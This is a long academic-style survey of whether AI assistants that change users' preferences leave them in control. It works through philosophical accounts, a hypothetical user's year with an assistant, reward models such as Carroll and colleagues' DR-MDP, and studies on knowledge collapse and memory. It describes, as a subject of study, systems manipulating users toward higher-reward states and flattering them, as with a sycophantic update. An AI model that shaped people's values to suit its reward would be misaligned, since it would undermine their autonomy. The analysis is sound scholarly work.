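The tracing condition requires that people can trace what a system does back to at least one human who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it. That human can be a designer or a user. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to respond properly when they crash but is still responsible for deciding to drink. The condition also creates duties for people whose job is to oversee machines, such as checking beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do.

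On this account, the reasons that a system tracks may belong to its designers, its operators or lawmakers rather than its users, so a feed might be under its company's meaningful control without being under its users' control. A system can also be under meaningful human control while it serves bad goals, because control is necessary for a good outcome but does not guarantee one.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, the process behind a person's decision must respond to reasons and be the person's own. The ownership condition excludes brainwashing, indoctrination, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging. The version for machines replaces ownership with tracing, which concerns who understands the system and can answer for it, and largely leaves out whether the reasons are the person's own. This omission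 matters little for a missile system, which is unlikely to change what its commander values, but a great deal for an assistant that gives daily advice.

### The circularity problem

The difficulty can be set out as an argument about tracking:

1. A system is under a person's control only if it responds to that person's reasons.
2. Some systems change the reasons of the people who use them.
3. A system that has changed a person's reasons can respond to the new ones as accurately as it would have responded to the old ones.
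4. The tracking test compares the system's behaviour with the reasons the person has now, and does not ask where those reasons came from.
5. Therefore a system can pass the tracking test partly because it has changed the person to fit what it does.

Suppose someone joins a video platform wanting three science videos for every celebrity video, but the feed shows three celebrity videos for every science video. Six months later the feed has the same mix, and the person now wants it. Someone who saw only that the feed perfectly matched the person's preferences could not tell which of the two had changed to fit the other.

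Tracking catches the crudest version of this. A feed that shows celebrities to everyone would keep doing so if a user came to prefer chess, so it does not respond to that user's reasons at all. A feed is harder to judge if it would switch to chess on request but also moves each user a little towards whatever keeps them watching. It passes the test because it really would behave differently if its user's reasons were different.

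Holding a system to the user's original reasons would not solve the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to accommodate changes in people's reasons. They are right to, since a meal planner that kept suggesting beef to someone who had become vegetarian would clearly be out of control. The goal-based account has the same difficulty, because a person can reliably reach goals that a system gave them.

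The argument shows that the problem is possible but does not establish how often it arises. Premise 2 is a factual claim, and its mathematical treatment depends on how one models changing preferences. Defenders of tracking and tracing could also say that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed the two conditions to keep people morally responsible for what machines do, and that a theory of responsibility need not also be a theory of independent thought. This defence is fair, but it means people who use assistants cannot take "under meaningful human control" as an assurance that their reasons are still their own.

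### Whether only good reasons count

One reply is that a system should respond to the reasons people actually have, whatever they want. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but not the normative reason she thinks she has.

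Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. People under hypnosis and people with irresistible addictions still act on their beliefs and desires, so control cannot consist of responding to those. They lack the ability to act on good reasons, such as the fact that stopping would give an addict a better life.

This blocks premise 4 of the circularity problem. If a chatbot persuades someone that four hours of sleep a night is enough, it has changed their motivating reasons, but their body still needs more sleep. If the chatbot then helps them sleep for four hours, its help is based on the belief it produced and doesn't take into account their need for more sleep, which counts against that belief.

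The reply works well for health, money and other matters where the facts do not depend much on what a person wants, but less well for taste, friendship, ambition and love. Whether someone has good reason to spend Saturdays at parties or in the garden depends partly on which they enjoy. If a system changes what they enjoy, it may also change what they have good reason to do, which makes the argument circular again.

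An assistant that secretly manipulated its user into exercising would be serving a good reason, but many people would still say the user was not in control. Someone would also have to decide which reasons are good, and an assistant that overruled its users for their own benefit would hardly be under their control.

Veluwenkamp raises the further difficulty that, on some moral theories, a good reason is a reason for everyone, so a system that responds to it isn't tracking any particular person's reasons. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer that many reasons come with a role. For example, a supervisor has reasons to make time for students that a stranger does not. This answer helps at work, where roles are fairly definite, but it helps less when an individual is deciding whether to take up the piano.

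### Whether the person would reject the change

The other main reply concerns how people came to have their desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentic. An off switch protects a user's freedom to stop using a tool, but their wish to keep using it may still not be autonomous.

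In the philosopher John Christman's historical theory of autonomy, a desire is, roughly, a person's own if they would not reject it on learning how it came about. This addresses the circularity problem directly, because autonomy no longer depends only on the match between a system and its user. Two people may both want three celebrity videos for every science video. One learns that the taste came from a sister and is pleased. The other learns that a company kept testing which clips would hold their attention after midnight, and is angry. On Christman's theory, only the first person's taste is clearly autonomous.

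But the person who answers the question is the one the system has already changed. Someone whom an assistant has made more trusting of assistants may learn exactly how that happened and approve. Christman's theory partly allows for this. As the encyclopedia's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain, approval does not count if it is given under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. This excludes approval from someone who has been brainwashed, and perhaps from a user too exhausted or dependent to think clearly, but not from someone who can still reason well but whose underlying values have been altered.

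One might then ask whether those values, and the values behind them, passed the same test. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes the worry that such reflection either never ends or stops at an arbitrary point. It reports that most theorists think reflection can end in a non-arbitrary way, though they disagree about how.

The earlier self has no special authority to judge the change either. Many 15-year-olds would dislike the idea of one day enjoying gardening and going to bed early. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains the problem using the choice to have a child. Before having a child, a person cannot fully know what it will be like, and having the child may change what they care about. So they cannot settle the choice just by consulting their present preferences, and they do not yet have their future ones. Paul suggests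 that people may choose such an experience to discover who they will become.

On this view, people can exercise control by choosing to change. A shy person who starts talking to a companion chatbot in the hope of becoming more outgoing has made roughly this sort of choice. But Paul's examples are choices that people recognise as momentous. Someone who downloads an app to organise a calendar has not decided to find out who they will become, and may never face that decision.

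### Parents, teachers and friends

Outside influence can change a person's values without taking away their control, since otherwise nobody would ever have had control. Parents give children a language, a diet and often a religion before the children can object. *The social dimension of autonomy*, which discusses the philosopher Axel Honneth, accepts that people develop the capacities for autonomy only through recognition by others. Other people's influence therefore cannot simply count against autonomy, because nobody would become autonomous without it.

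This objection defeats the claim that a tool takes control away whenever it changes what someone wants, but not the narrower claim that some ways of changing people take control away. People already distinguish between human influences in this way. A good teacher gives reasons that a pupil can dispute and prepares the pupil to manage alone, whereas a controlling partner cuts a person off from anyone who might disagree. *The social dimension of autonomy* also argues that people can be dominated without experiencing it as such, so a user's contentment does not prove that they are in control.

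An AI assistant could resemble either the teacher or the controlling partner, but it differs from most human influences in practical ways. A child usually hears from several adults who contradict one another, while a person may put every question to one assistant. People can influence their friends in return, and can often see their friends' motives. No parent can change the advice that millions of households receive in a single day, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. These differences are some reason to be more suspicious of assistants, but they are differences of degree, and several also apply to a cult or a state broadcaster.

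### A year with an assistant

Suppose a woman called Ruth starts using an AI assistant for diet, dating and scheduling in January. She wants to lower her cholesterol and keep cooking with her sister on Sundays. She hopes to meet a partner who wants children, and she plays the viola in an amateur orchestra on Tuesday evenings. The company that makes the assistant trains it to make suggestions that users accept, and nobody there has a view about how Ruth should live.

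The assistant makes about six suggestions a day, or 2,200 in the year, and Ruth accepts about 1,500. On busy days it offers quick, healthy meals for one. It proposes dates with people who live nearby and reply promptly, because she tends to say yes to those. When she has an early meeting on Wednesday, it offers to send her apologies to the orchestra. She attends nine of the ten rehearsals in the first quarter, seven in the second, four in the third and one in the fourth.

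By December her cholesterol is down. She finds the Sunday cooking a chore and has mostly stopped. She is seeing two people casually and no longer wants children. She has left the orchestra and does not miss it, and she is quite happy. Suppose also that without the assistant she would still have the goals she had in January.

She passes each separate check for control. She can turn the assistant off, and did so for two weeks in August. She can correctly explain that it learns from what she accepts. She accepted every suggestion that took effect and rejected about 700 others. Researchers looking for situational disempowerment (false beliefs, borrowed value judgments or actions against one's own values in a given situation) might find none in any single exchange. Yet her goals have changed, and the accounts differ on whether she has lost control.

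| Account | What it asks about Ruth | Is this a loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals (Chin and colleagues) | Do her everyday goals still serve her higher ones? | Yes, if she still values family and music more deeply than her habits suggest. If those values have gone too, the four requirements find no failure |
| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Does the assistant respond to her reasons, and does someone understand it and answer for it? | No |
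| Good reasons (from Veluwenkamp) | Does it respond to the facts that count for and against her choices? | Probably, if seeing less of her sister is bad for her. On children there may be no answer |
| Personal history (Christman) | Would she reject the changes on learning how they came about? | Yes, if she would. If she would not, only a failure of reflection could make it one |

Baum and colleagues describe a similar case at work. A research leader lets an AI agent manage her appointments, and each refusal is easy to justify. But over a week, the agent turns away a disproportionate number of students, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. The research leader is committed to mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but to see it she would have to review the week's decisions together rather than one at a time.

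Ruth could review her whole year and see nothing wrong, because she no longer holds the commitment that would have made her object. Baum and colleagues recommend that people write down their purposes and limits before an agent starts work and revise them as they inspect the results. With a note from January, Ruth would at least see that she had changed. She could not tell from it whether the change was a mistake, since she might read it only as a record of what she used to think.

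The historical test seems the most useful of the four here, because it can give different answers for different users and it identifies what Ruth would need to find out. If she learned that the assistant had offered to cancel rehearsals mainly on evenings when tired users tend to accept, she might be angry, or she might not mind. To ask her fairly, someone would need the company's records of why the assistant made each suggestion, and some idea of what her year would have been like without it. In practice, that means comparing her with similar people who did not use an assistant.

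## Mathematical models of systems that change preferences and knowledge

Economists have an argument that a useful tool cannot harm a sensible user. Suppose each option a has a value to a person, v(a), and a cost in time, money or effort, c(a), and the person always picks the option with the highest v(a) − c(a). An efficiency tool lowers some of the costs or adds new options. The option they would have picked without the tool is still available and costs no more than before, so their best result with the tool is at least as good.

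Ruth's Tuesday evenings are an example, with invented numbers. In January, a rehearsal is worth 10 to her, minus 4 for travel and effort, for a net gain of 6. An evening at home is worth 3 and takes no travel or effort. An app that finds her a lift might reduce the 4 to 2 and raise her net gain from the rehearsal to 8. If it finds no lift, she takes the bus and still gains 6.

The argument depends on several conditions. Ruth has to understand her options, since an app that gave her the wrong address could ruin the evening. Other people's use of the app must not change their behaviour in ways that hurt her. Her preferences must also stay the same. Suppose that by December, after a year with her assistant, a rehearsal is worth only 3 to her and an evening at home is worth 5. With the old travel cost of 4, a rehearsal has a net value of −1, so she stays in. By her December preferences she is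 6 better off at home than at the rehearsal, but by her January preferences she is 3 worse off. Both sums are correct, so whether the assistant has helped her depends on which preferences one uses.

### Rewards that depend on a state of mind

The standard model of an AI system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action. One reward function applies throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person might be in. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, and write it as

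M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in, and sₜ is its state at step t.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, and θₜ is their cognitive state at step t. It includes anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, and aₜ is the action it takes at step t.
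- T gives the probability of each possible sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁, given sₜ, θₜ and aₜ. This is where the system's action can change the person.
- Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to action aₜ when it takes the world from sₜ to sₜ₊₁.

A person can assign a reward to something that will happen when they are in a different state of mind. For example, someone sober can object to a friend handing them the car keys later, when they are drunk and asking for them.

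A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon H is the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it gives the highest expected total of Rθ over those H steps, with the same θ used at every step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Ruth's case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy by her January preferences would get her to rehearsals and the best policy by her December preferences would not.

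### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob is in either a natural or an influenced cognitive state. At each step an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural state. The rewards are as follows.

| Bob's cognitive state | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
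|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Once influenced, he wants it always to show him the material, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

One apparently reasonable approach, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, is to score each step by what Bob thinks at the time. Bob starts in his natural state, so the first showing scores −100, but it changes him, and each later showing scores 100. Over H steps the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H if the system does nothing.

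| Steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 |
| 10 | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the policy with the highest real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if nobody intends it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning maximise something close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

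Adding −100 to 900 assumes that a unit of reward means the same to Bob in both states. A defender of real-time reward needs this assumption to argue that Bob is better off, but philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons. Bob also cannot protect himself by objecting more strongly. Over ten steps, he would have to score the first showing below −800 to make doing nothing the better policy, but his influenced self could then raise his own scores in response, and this escalation could continue without end.

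Shortening the horizon removes the incentive in Bob's case but can create others. Carroll and colleagues describe a feed in which clickbait brings a high reward immediately but later makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead picks the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon takes account of the lost trust. They also prove that a long horizon can create an incentive to change the person, in cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the system can achieve a higher average reward after changing the person than the best average it can achieve otherwise, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

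### Judging by the preferences Bob started with

If the system uses Bob's initial preferences throughout, it does nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 100, while showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −1,000.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers measure his preferences, showing him more conspiracy content scores 1,000 over ten steps, and doing nothing scores −1,000. If he then drifted back to his natural state, the highest-scoring policy would be to make him a conspiracy theorist again, whatever he now said he wanted. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Measuring Bob's preferences again every few months may not help, because he will keep asking for the same thing as long as the system keeps him influenced.

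An assistant that optimises for a person's initial preferences can also change them into someone who is unhappy with the result. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet. If the assistant maximises reward as measured by this early ambition, it encourages him to become a poet and remain one, even though he hates the life once he has it.

Carroll and colleagues then describe a second case with exactly the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She does not want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards can give both answers. Whatever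 makes the cases different, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false, has to come from outside the model.

### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight objectives, each a different rule for whose evaluations to add up.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts? | Result if Bob starts in his natural state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Shows conspiracy theories, from three steps onwards | Favours turning people into users who give higher rewards |
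| Final reward | The person at the end | Shows conspiracy theories, even with one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Does nothing | Lock-in, and cases like Derek's |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Does nothing | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they would have changed anyway | Does nothing | Rules out good influence too |
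| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later steps | Does nothing | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Does nothing | May rule out everything except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues found that every objective they examined either favours harmful influence in some cases or is too cautious to be very useful. They compare one of these, "final reward", which judges outcomes by the preferences a person ends up with, to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, when flattery may already have won them over. Chat records are needed to test whether users do prefer flattering replies.

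ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, allows the system to influence people only if every version of them would be at least as well off as if it had done nothing:

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

Here EUθ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π as a person in cognitive state θ would score it. The designers pick a policy that passes and that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The test is strict enough to rule out every policy that ever shows Bob conspiracy theories, because by his natural preferences a single showing replaces a reward of 10 with one of −100. The numbers are the same for Diana, so the trainer may not nudge her either.

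The examples are small and use invented numbers, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often real systems fail in these ways. The model also makes the designers' task easier by assuming that they already know every version of the person and what would turn one into another. Even with that knowledge, the versions would still disagree. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

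### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that because doing nothing always passes the ParetoUD test, a system that relied on it would often do nothing. They consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, and ask how to limit it. Their model treats a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

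- *Inner coherence:* it must not set the layers too much against one another, for example by feeding a want that undermines a value.
- *Reflective endorsement:* the person, looking back at the end, must not regret too much of what happened.
- *Bounded influence:* the person's preferences must stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity:* the system must not, on average, make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
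- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less certain the system's estimate of what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open.

Epistemic integrity distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. This improves on a model that gives both cases the same numbers. But epistemic integrity does not help Ruth, who has no false beliefs. Reflective endorsement may not help her either, because it relies on the preferences she has at the end of the year, which brings back the circularity problem.

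Bounded influence suits Ruth's case better. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and those expected under the baseline. If a rehearsal in December is worth 3 to Ruth but would have been worth 10 without the assistant, the distance is 7. A limit of 2 would have required the company to change the assistant's behaviour well before December. But software that gave a bored pupil a love of music would break the same limit, so Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary and suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education. Because the measure compares averages, a system that was equally likely to raise or lower the value of a rehearsal by 7 would show a distance of zero.

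Kanwal and Tran present the work as a sketch. They leave open how to define the layers, how to measure distance, what baseline to use and how much change to tolerate. They also concede that using how people would be without intervention as the baseline would protect an existing addiction or prejudice, and that someone still has to make value judgments about which changes are improvements. Constructive Alignment divides the question of whose preferences should count into smaller ones that designers can discuss, but does not eliminate the original question.

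### Whether tastes change at all

The economists Stigler and Becker would deny that Ruth's tastes have changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they propose that tastes are stable over time and similar from person to person, and that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. They count the effort it takes to enjoy something as part of its price.

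Their main example is music. People do not want hours of listening as such, they argue, but appreciation, which a listener produces from time and skill:

M = M(t, S)

M is the amount of music appreciation, t is the time spent on music and S is the person's "consumption capital", the skill and experience built up from earlier listening and education. A person with more capital gets more appreciation from each hour, so each unit of appreciation takes less time, and they may listen more for the same reason that people buy more of something when its price falls. With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the capital, so the user needs more of the drug for the same euphoria. If the user is unwilling to accept much less euphoria as each unit takes more heroin, heroin use rises even while euphoria falls.

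This account fits Ruth's Tuesdays fairly well. If she values her time at £12 an hour and in January gets three units of enjoyment from an hour of playing, each unit costs her £4. By the autumn she has missed so many rehearsals that she plays badly and gets only one unit an hour, which costs her £12. She stays at home because music has become expensive for her, although she likes it as much as ever. The account also offers a way out of normative ambiguity, because if her tastes stay the same all year, there is a single correct answer to whether the assistant made her better off.

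That answer could easily be no. Stigler and Becker argue that someone who uses heroin is better off than if others had prevented it, but only if the user accurately foresaw the harm. Ruth did not foresee that she would lose the skill that made rehearsals fun if she stayed at home on busy Tuesdays. An assistant can therefore harm its user even if tastes never change, by weakening a skill whose value the user underestimated. If the reply is right, mind-shaping tools change fewer things, but they still change skills.

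The claim that tastes are stable is hard to test. Stigler and Becker say that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. Gene Callahan, writing in Mises Daily in 2001, objected that they had ruled out changes in taste by definition, since they relabelled every such change as a change in consumption capital. The relabelling is more convincing for the viola than for Ruth's wish to have children, because it is hard to say what skill at wanting children she could have lost.

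Carroll and colleagues accept part of the economists' point. They agree that someone who refuses a second breakfast has not changed preferences in any deep sense, and that a change in beliefs should probably not count as a change in preferences either. But current methods of learning what people want cannot reliably separate tastes from beliefs, moods and habits. For example, a feed trained on clicks responds the same way whether its user has acquired a new taste or only a new skill.

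### How accurate advice can erode shared knowledge

A tool that everybody uses can also leave people worse off without changing anyone's tastes. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which every person makes the best choice open to them and accurate AI advice may still destroy what the community knows. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, and make four main assumptions:

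- Good decisions need both kinds. Context-specific knowledge is worth nothing alone, as a list of symptoms is little use to a doctor who does not understand the disease.
- People who work on their own problems also add a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer traces a rare bug and posts the solution. Each contribution is so small that people ignore it when deciding how much effort to make.
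- The AI gives context-specific advice and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

The stock of general knowledge then follows the equation

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λIeₜ) + Σ²

X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community can estimate the general facts it needs. Each person makes an effort e and pools what they learn with a group of size I. λ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods.

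Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stock of general knowledge is 2, pooled learning adds 2 in each period and Σ² is 0.25. Then 1/(2 + 2) + 0.25 = 0.5, so the next stock is 1/0.5 = 2, and learning exactly offsets the knowledge lost as the world changes. If an accurate AI adviser then leads people to halve their effort, learning adds only 1. The stock falls to about 1.71 in the next period and would eventually settle at about 1.56 if effort stayed at its new level. But effort falls further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own cases.

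Whether the decline stops depends on ε, the percentage by which people's effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. When the stock, X, is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). The two shrink at the same rate when ε is 4. If a tiny stock falls to a tenth of its size, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a hundredth. The effort people choose falls only to a tenth if ε is 2, and the stock recovers, but it falls to a thousandth if ε is 6, and the stock keeps shrinking.

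Below the threshold of 4, better AI advice reduces general knowledge but never eliminates it. Above 4, a community that starts below a tipping point loses all its general knowledge. More accurate advice raises the tipping point. Past a critical level of accuracy, the community loses all its general knowledge wherever it starts, which Acemoglu and colleagues call complete collapse. People then have excellent advice about their own circumstances but lack the understanding to use it.

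Welfare can fall well before that. Each improvement in accuracy helps people's current decisions less than the one before, and does more damage through lost general knowledge. Suppose four successive improvements raise welfare by 10, 6, 3 and 1 through better advice, and lower it by 1, 2, 4 and 8 through lost knowledge. Overall, the first two raise welfare by 9 and 4, and the last two lower it by 1 and 7. Under a technical condition on how much people know about their own circumstances beforehand, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare has a single peak as accuracy increases. In some cases the peak is at zero accuracy, so any such AI lowers long-run welfare.

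Each person in this model is right to take the advice, since refusing it alone would gain them nothing. But together, people can still lose control of their goals without any AI gaining that control.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a two-stage remedy in which a regulator first suppresses personalised AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then allows it back with enough added noise to keep its accuracy at the best level. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls that level a "sweet spot". In the model, better pooling of what people learn, for instance through public forums and open repositories, raises welfare at any level of AI accuracy. It also seems much easier to defend in public than a rule that deliberately makes medical advice worse.

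### People who keep knowledge alive

The people in the model are all alike, live for one period and learn only to solve their own problems. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this leaves out overlapping generations. Anthropologists have found that in every human population studied, including hunter-gatherers, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still economically productive. Robbins compares these women to senior experts who maintain and pass on knowledge for the sake of others. AI advice does not discourage these experts as it does a novice, because they are not working to solve their own problems.

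This criticism changes the result, because if such people add a fixed amount in every period, the stock can never reach zero. In the invented example above, a contribution of 0.1, a twentieth of what the whole community once added, would hold the stock at about 0.58 even if everyone else stopped learning, but that is far below the original 2. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar result for a steady supply of new general knowledge generated by AI. The stock never reaches zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. Robbins's argument also depends on a continuing supply of experts. Today's senior doctors were once novices who had to work out diagnoses for themselves, and if novices stop doing so, there may be fewer experts in thirty years.

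The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is already wrong in some fields. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the answer, as in games, formal proof and the search for faster algorithms. The assumption is more plausible for questions whose answers are slow or expensive to check, such as how to run a school.

In another model, from Baumann and Akçay's *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), people can do a task themselves, use AI or not do it at all. The harm comes from the AI's output, which gets worse and less varied as developers train new models on the output of old ones. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work in which people avoid a similar trap if they relearn something for themselves whenever an answer copied from AI fails. This suggests that the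 outcome depends partly on what people do after a bad answer, which the basic knowledge-collapse model leaves out.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that Acemoglu and colleagues never estimate ε, although complete collapse depends on it. The value of ε probably differs between professions, and compulsory training may keep it low in medicine. Without an estimate, nobody can say whether any real community is near a tipping point, or use the model to calculate the date or probability of a collapse.

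The evidence closest to the model comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. This fits the prediction that people who get private answers stop contributing to public ones. Kallel and El Louadi note that it would also fit a move to private chats and company wikis, where the reasoning continues but researchers can't see it. Programmers may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems and shared what they learned elsewhere. We can't distinguish between these explanations by counting questions on one website, or tell whether the programmers who stopped asking know any less.

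## Comparisons of people with a tool, without it and after losing it

To find out whether programmers who get private answers from AI know less, someone would have to test them without the AI and compare them with similar programmers who had never used it. Researchers have made comparisons like this for several tools, starting with writing. The worry behind these comparisons is very old. Cecutti and Lee, in *Your smartphone is not making you dumber*, quote Plato's Socrates, who expected writing to make people forgetful because they would rely on external marks instead of their own memories.

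### Literacy in Uzbekistan and Liberia

Alexander Luria, a psychologist who worked with Vygotsky, led expeditions to Central Asia in 1931 and 1932, mainly to villages in Uzbekistan. The Soviet government was setting up schools and collective farms there, so some villagers had recently learned to read while their neighbours had not. Luria published the full results only in the 1970s, in *Cognitive Development*.

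In one test, an interviewer showed people drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which three belonged together. People with some schooling usually left out the log because the other three are tools, while illiterate peasants tended to keep it because a saw is no use without wood. In tests like this, 21 of 26 illiterate peasants from remote villages grouped things by how people use them together, and all 12 young people with a year or two of school grouped them by category.

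Another test used a syllogism. The interviewer said that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Many illiterate peasants would not answer. They said they had never been there and that the interviewer should ask someone who had.

Luria concluded that social change had altered how people reasoned. But the villagers who could read were also younger, had been to school and had more practice at answering odd questions from officials, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of literacy. The peasants who refused to describe bears they had never seen may also have been following a sensible rule about what to tell strangers, and they reasoned more readily about things they knew.

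Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learned to read without going to school. Vai people devised their own script of about 200 characters in the 19th century. In the 1970s, men typically learned it from a friend or relative and used it for letters and accounts. Other Vai learned Arabic in Qur'anic schools or English in government schools, and many could not read at all. Scribner and Cole could therefore study literacy separately from schooling.

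*The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that people who read only the Vai script were not generally better at sorting objects or solving logic problems than people who could not read. People who had attended English-language schools were better at explaining their answers. However, readers of the Vai script gave clearer instructions for a board game to someone who had never seen it, probably because letter-writers have to explain things to people who are not there. They were also better at understanding sentences that the researchers played one syllable at a time. People who had studied the Qur'an, which pupils learn by heart, were better at remembering a growing list of words in order.

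Nobody assigned the Vai to scripts at random, and a script used mostly for letters may affect thinking less than one with libraries and newspapers. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that reading changes thinking in general. Scribner and Cole argued that the changes depend on what people regularly do with a script, and the effects of software may likewise depend on how people use it.

### Search engines and memory

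Sparrow, Liu and Wegner tested a modern version of Socrates' worry in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). In their best-known experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. The researchers told some of them that the computer would save what they typed, and others that it would delete it. People who expected the computer to delete the statements recalled more of them. This happened whether or not the researchers had asked them to remember the statements, as Nautilus' *Reports of a Baleful Internet Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2021) explains.

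Later attempts to repeat the work had mixed results. Another of the 2011 experiments had suggested that hard questions make people think of computers. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated it as one of 21 social science experiments and did not find the effect. Schooler and Storm (2021) reproduced the difference between saved and deleted information, but only when people had reason to trust the computer to save it.

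Even where the difference holds, it is an effect of having a tool. People put less effort into remembering what they expect to look up, much as they do with a shopping list. Cecutti and Lee make this point as part of a broader argument they first published with the philosopher Anthony Chemero in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021. They argue that the harms researchers have found from digital technology are temporary, and that there is no clear evidence of lasting damage to people's cognitive abilities. Phones may lower scores on a dull laboratory test simply because people care more about their messages than about the test.

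Lorenzo Cecutti also told Nautilus about a two-year study of students. Those who used smartphones in class got worse grades, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for stable characteristics such as impulsiveness and family background. Cecutti did not consider the result definitive.

One of Cecutti's arguments is weaker. Nearly everyone in the 2011 experiments had probably used search engines for years. Cecutti reasons that if search engines had damaged their memories, they should have struggled to remember the statements in both conditions, but those who expected deletion remembered them well enough. This shows that they could still memorise trivia, but not that they could do so as well as they would have without search engines. A general decline would have lowered both groups' scores, and the experiment had no group of non-users for comparison.

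The argument also predates chatbots. Cecutti said in 2021 that computers "cannot think for us, or interpret and present findings for us". A person who asks a chatbot to explain a war may leave the interpretation to the chatbot, which they could not do by looking up the date of a battle.

### What researchers have studied so far

Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, drew on 565 empirical papers about digital technology and another 22 about AI. They deliberately looked for papers that documented harm, so their review cannot show whether technology does more harm than good. They present it as describing the upper limit of the risk.

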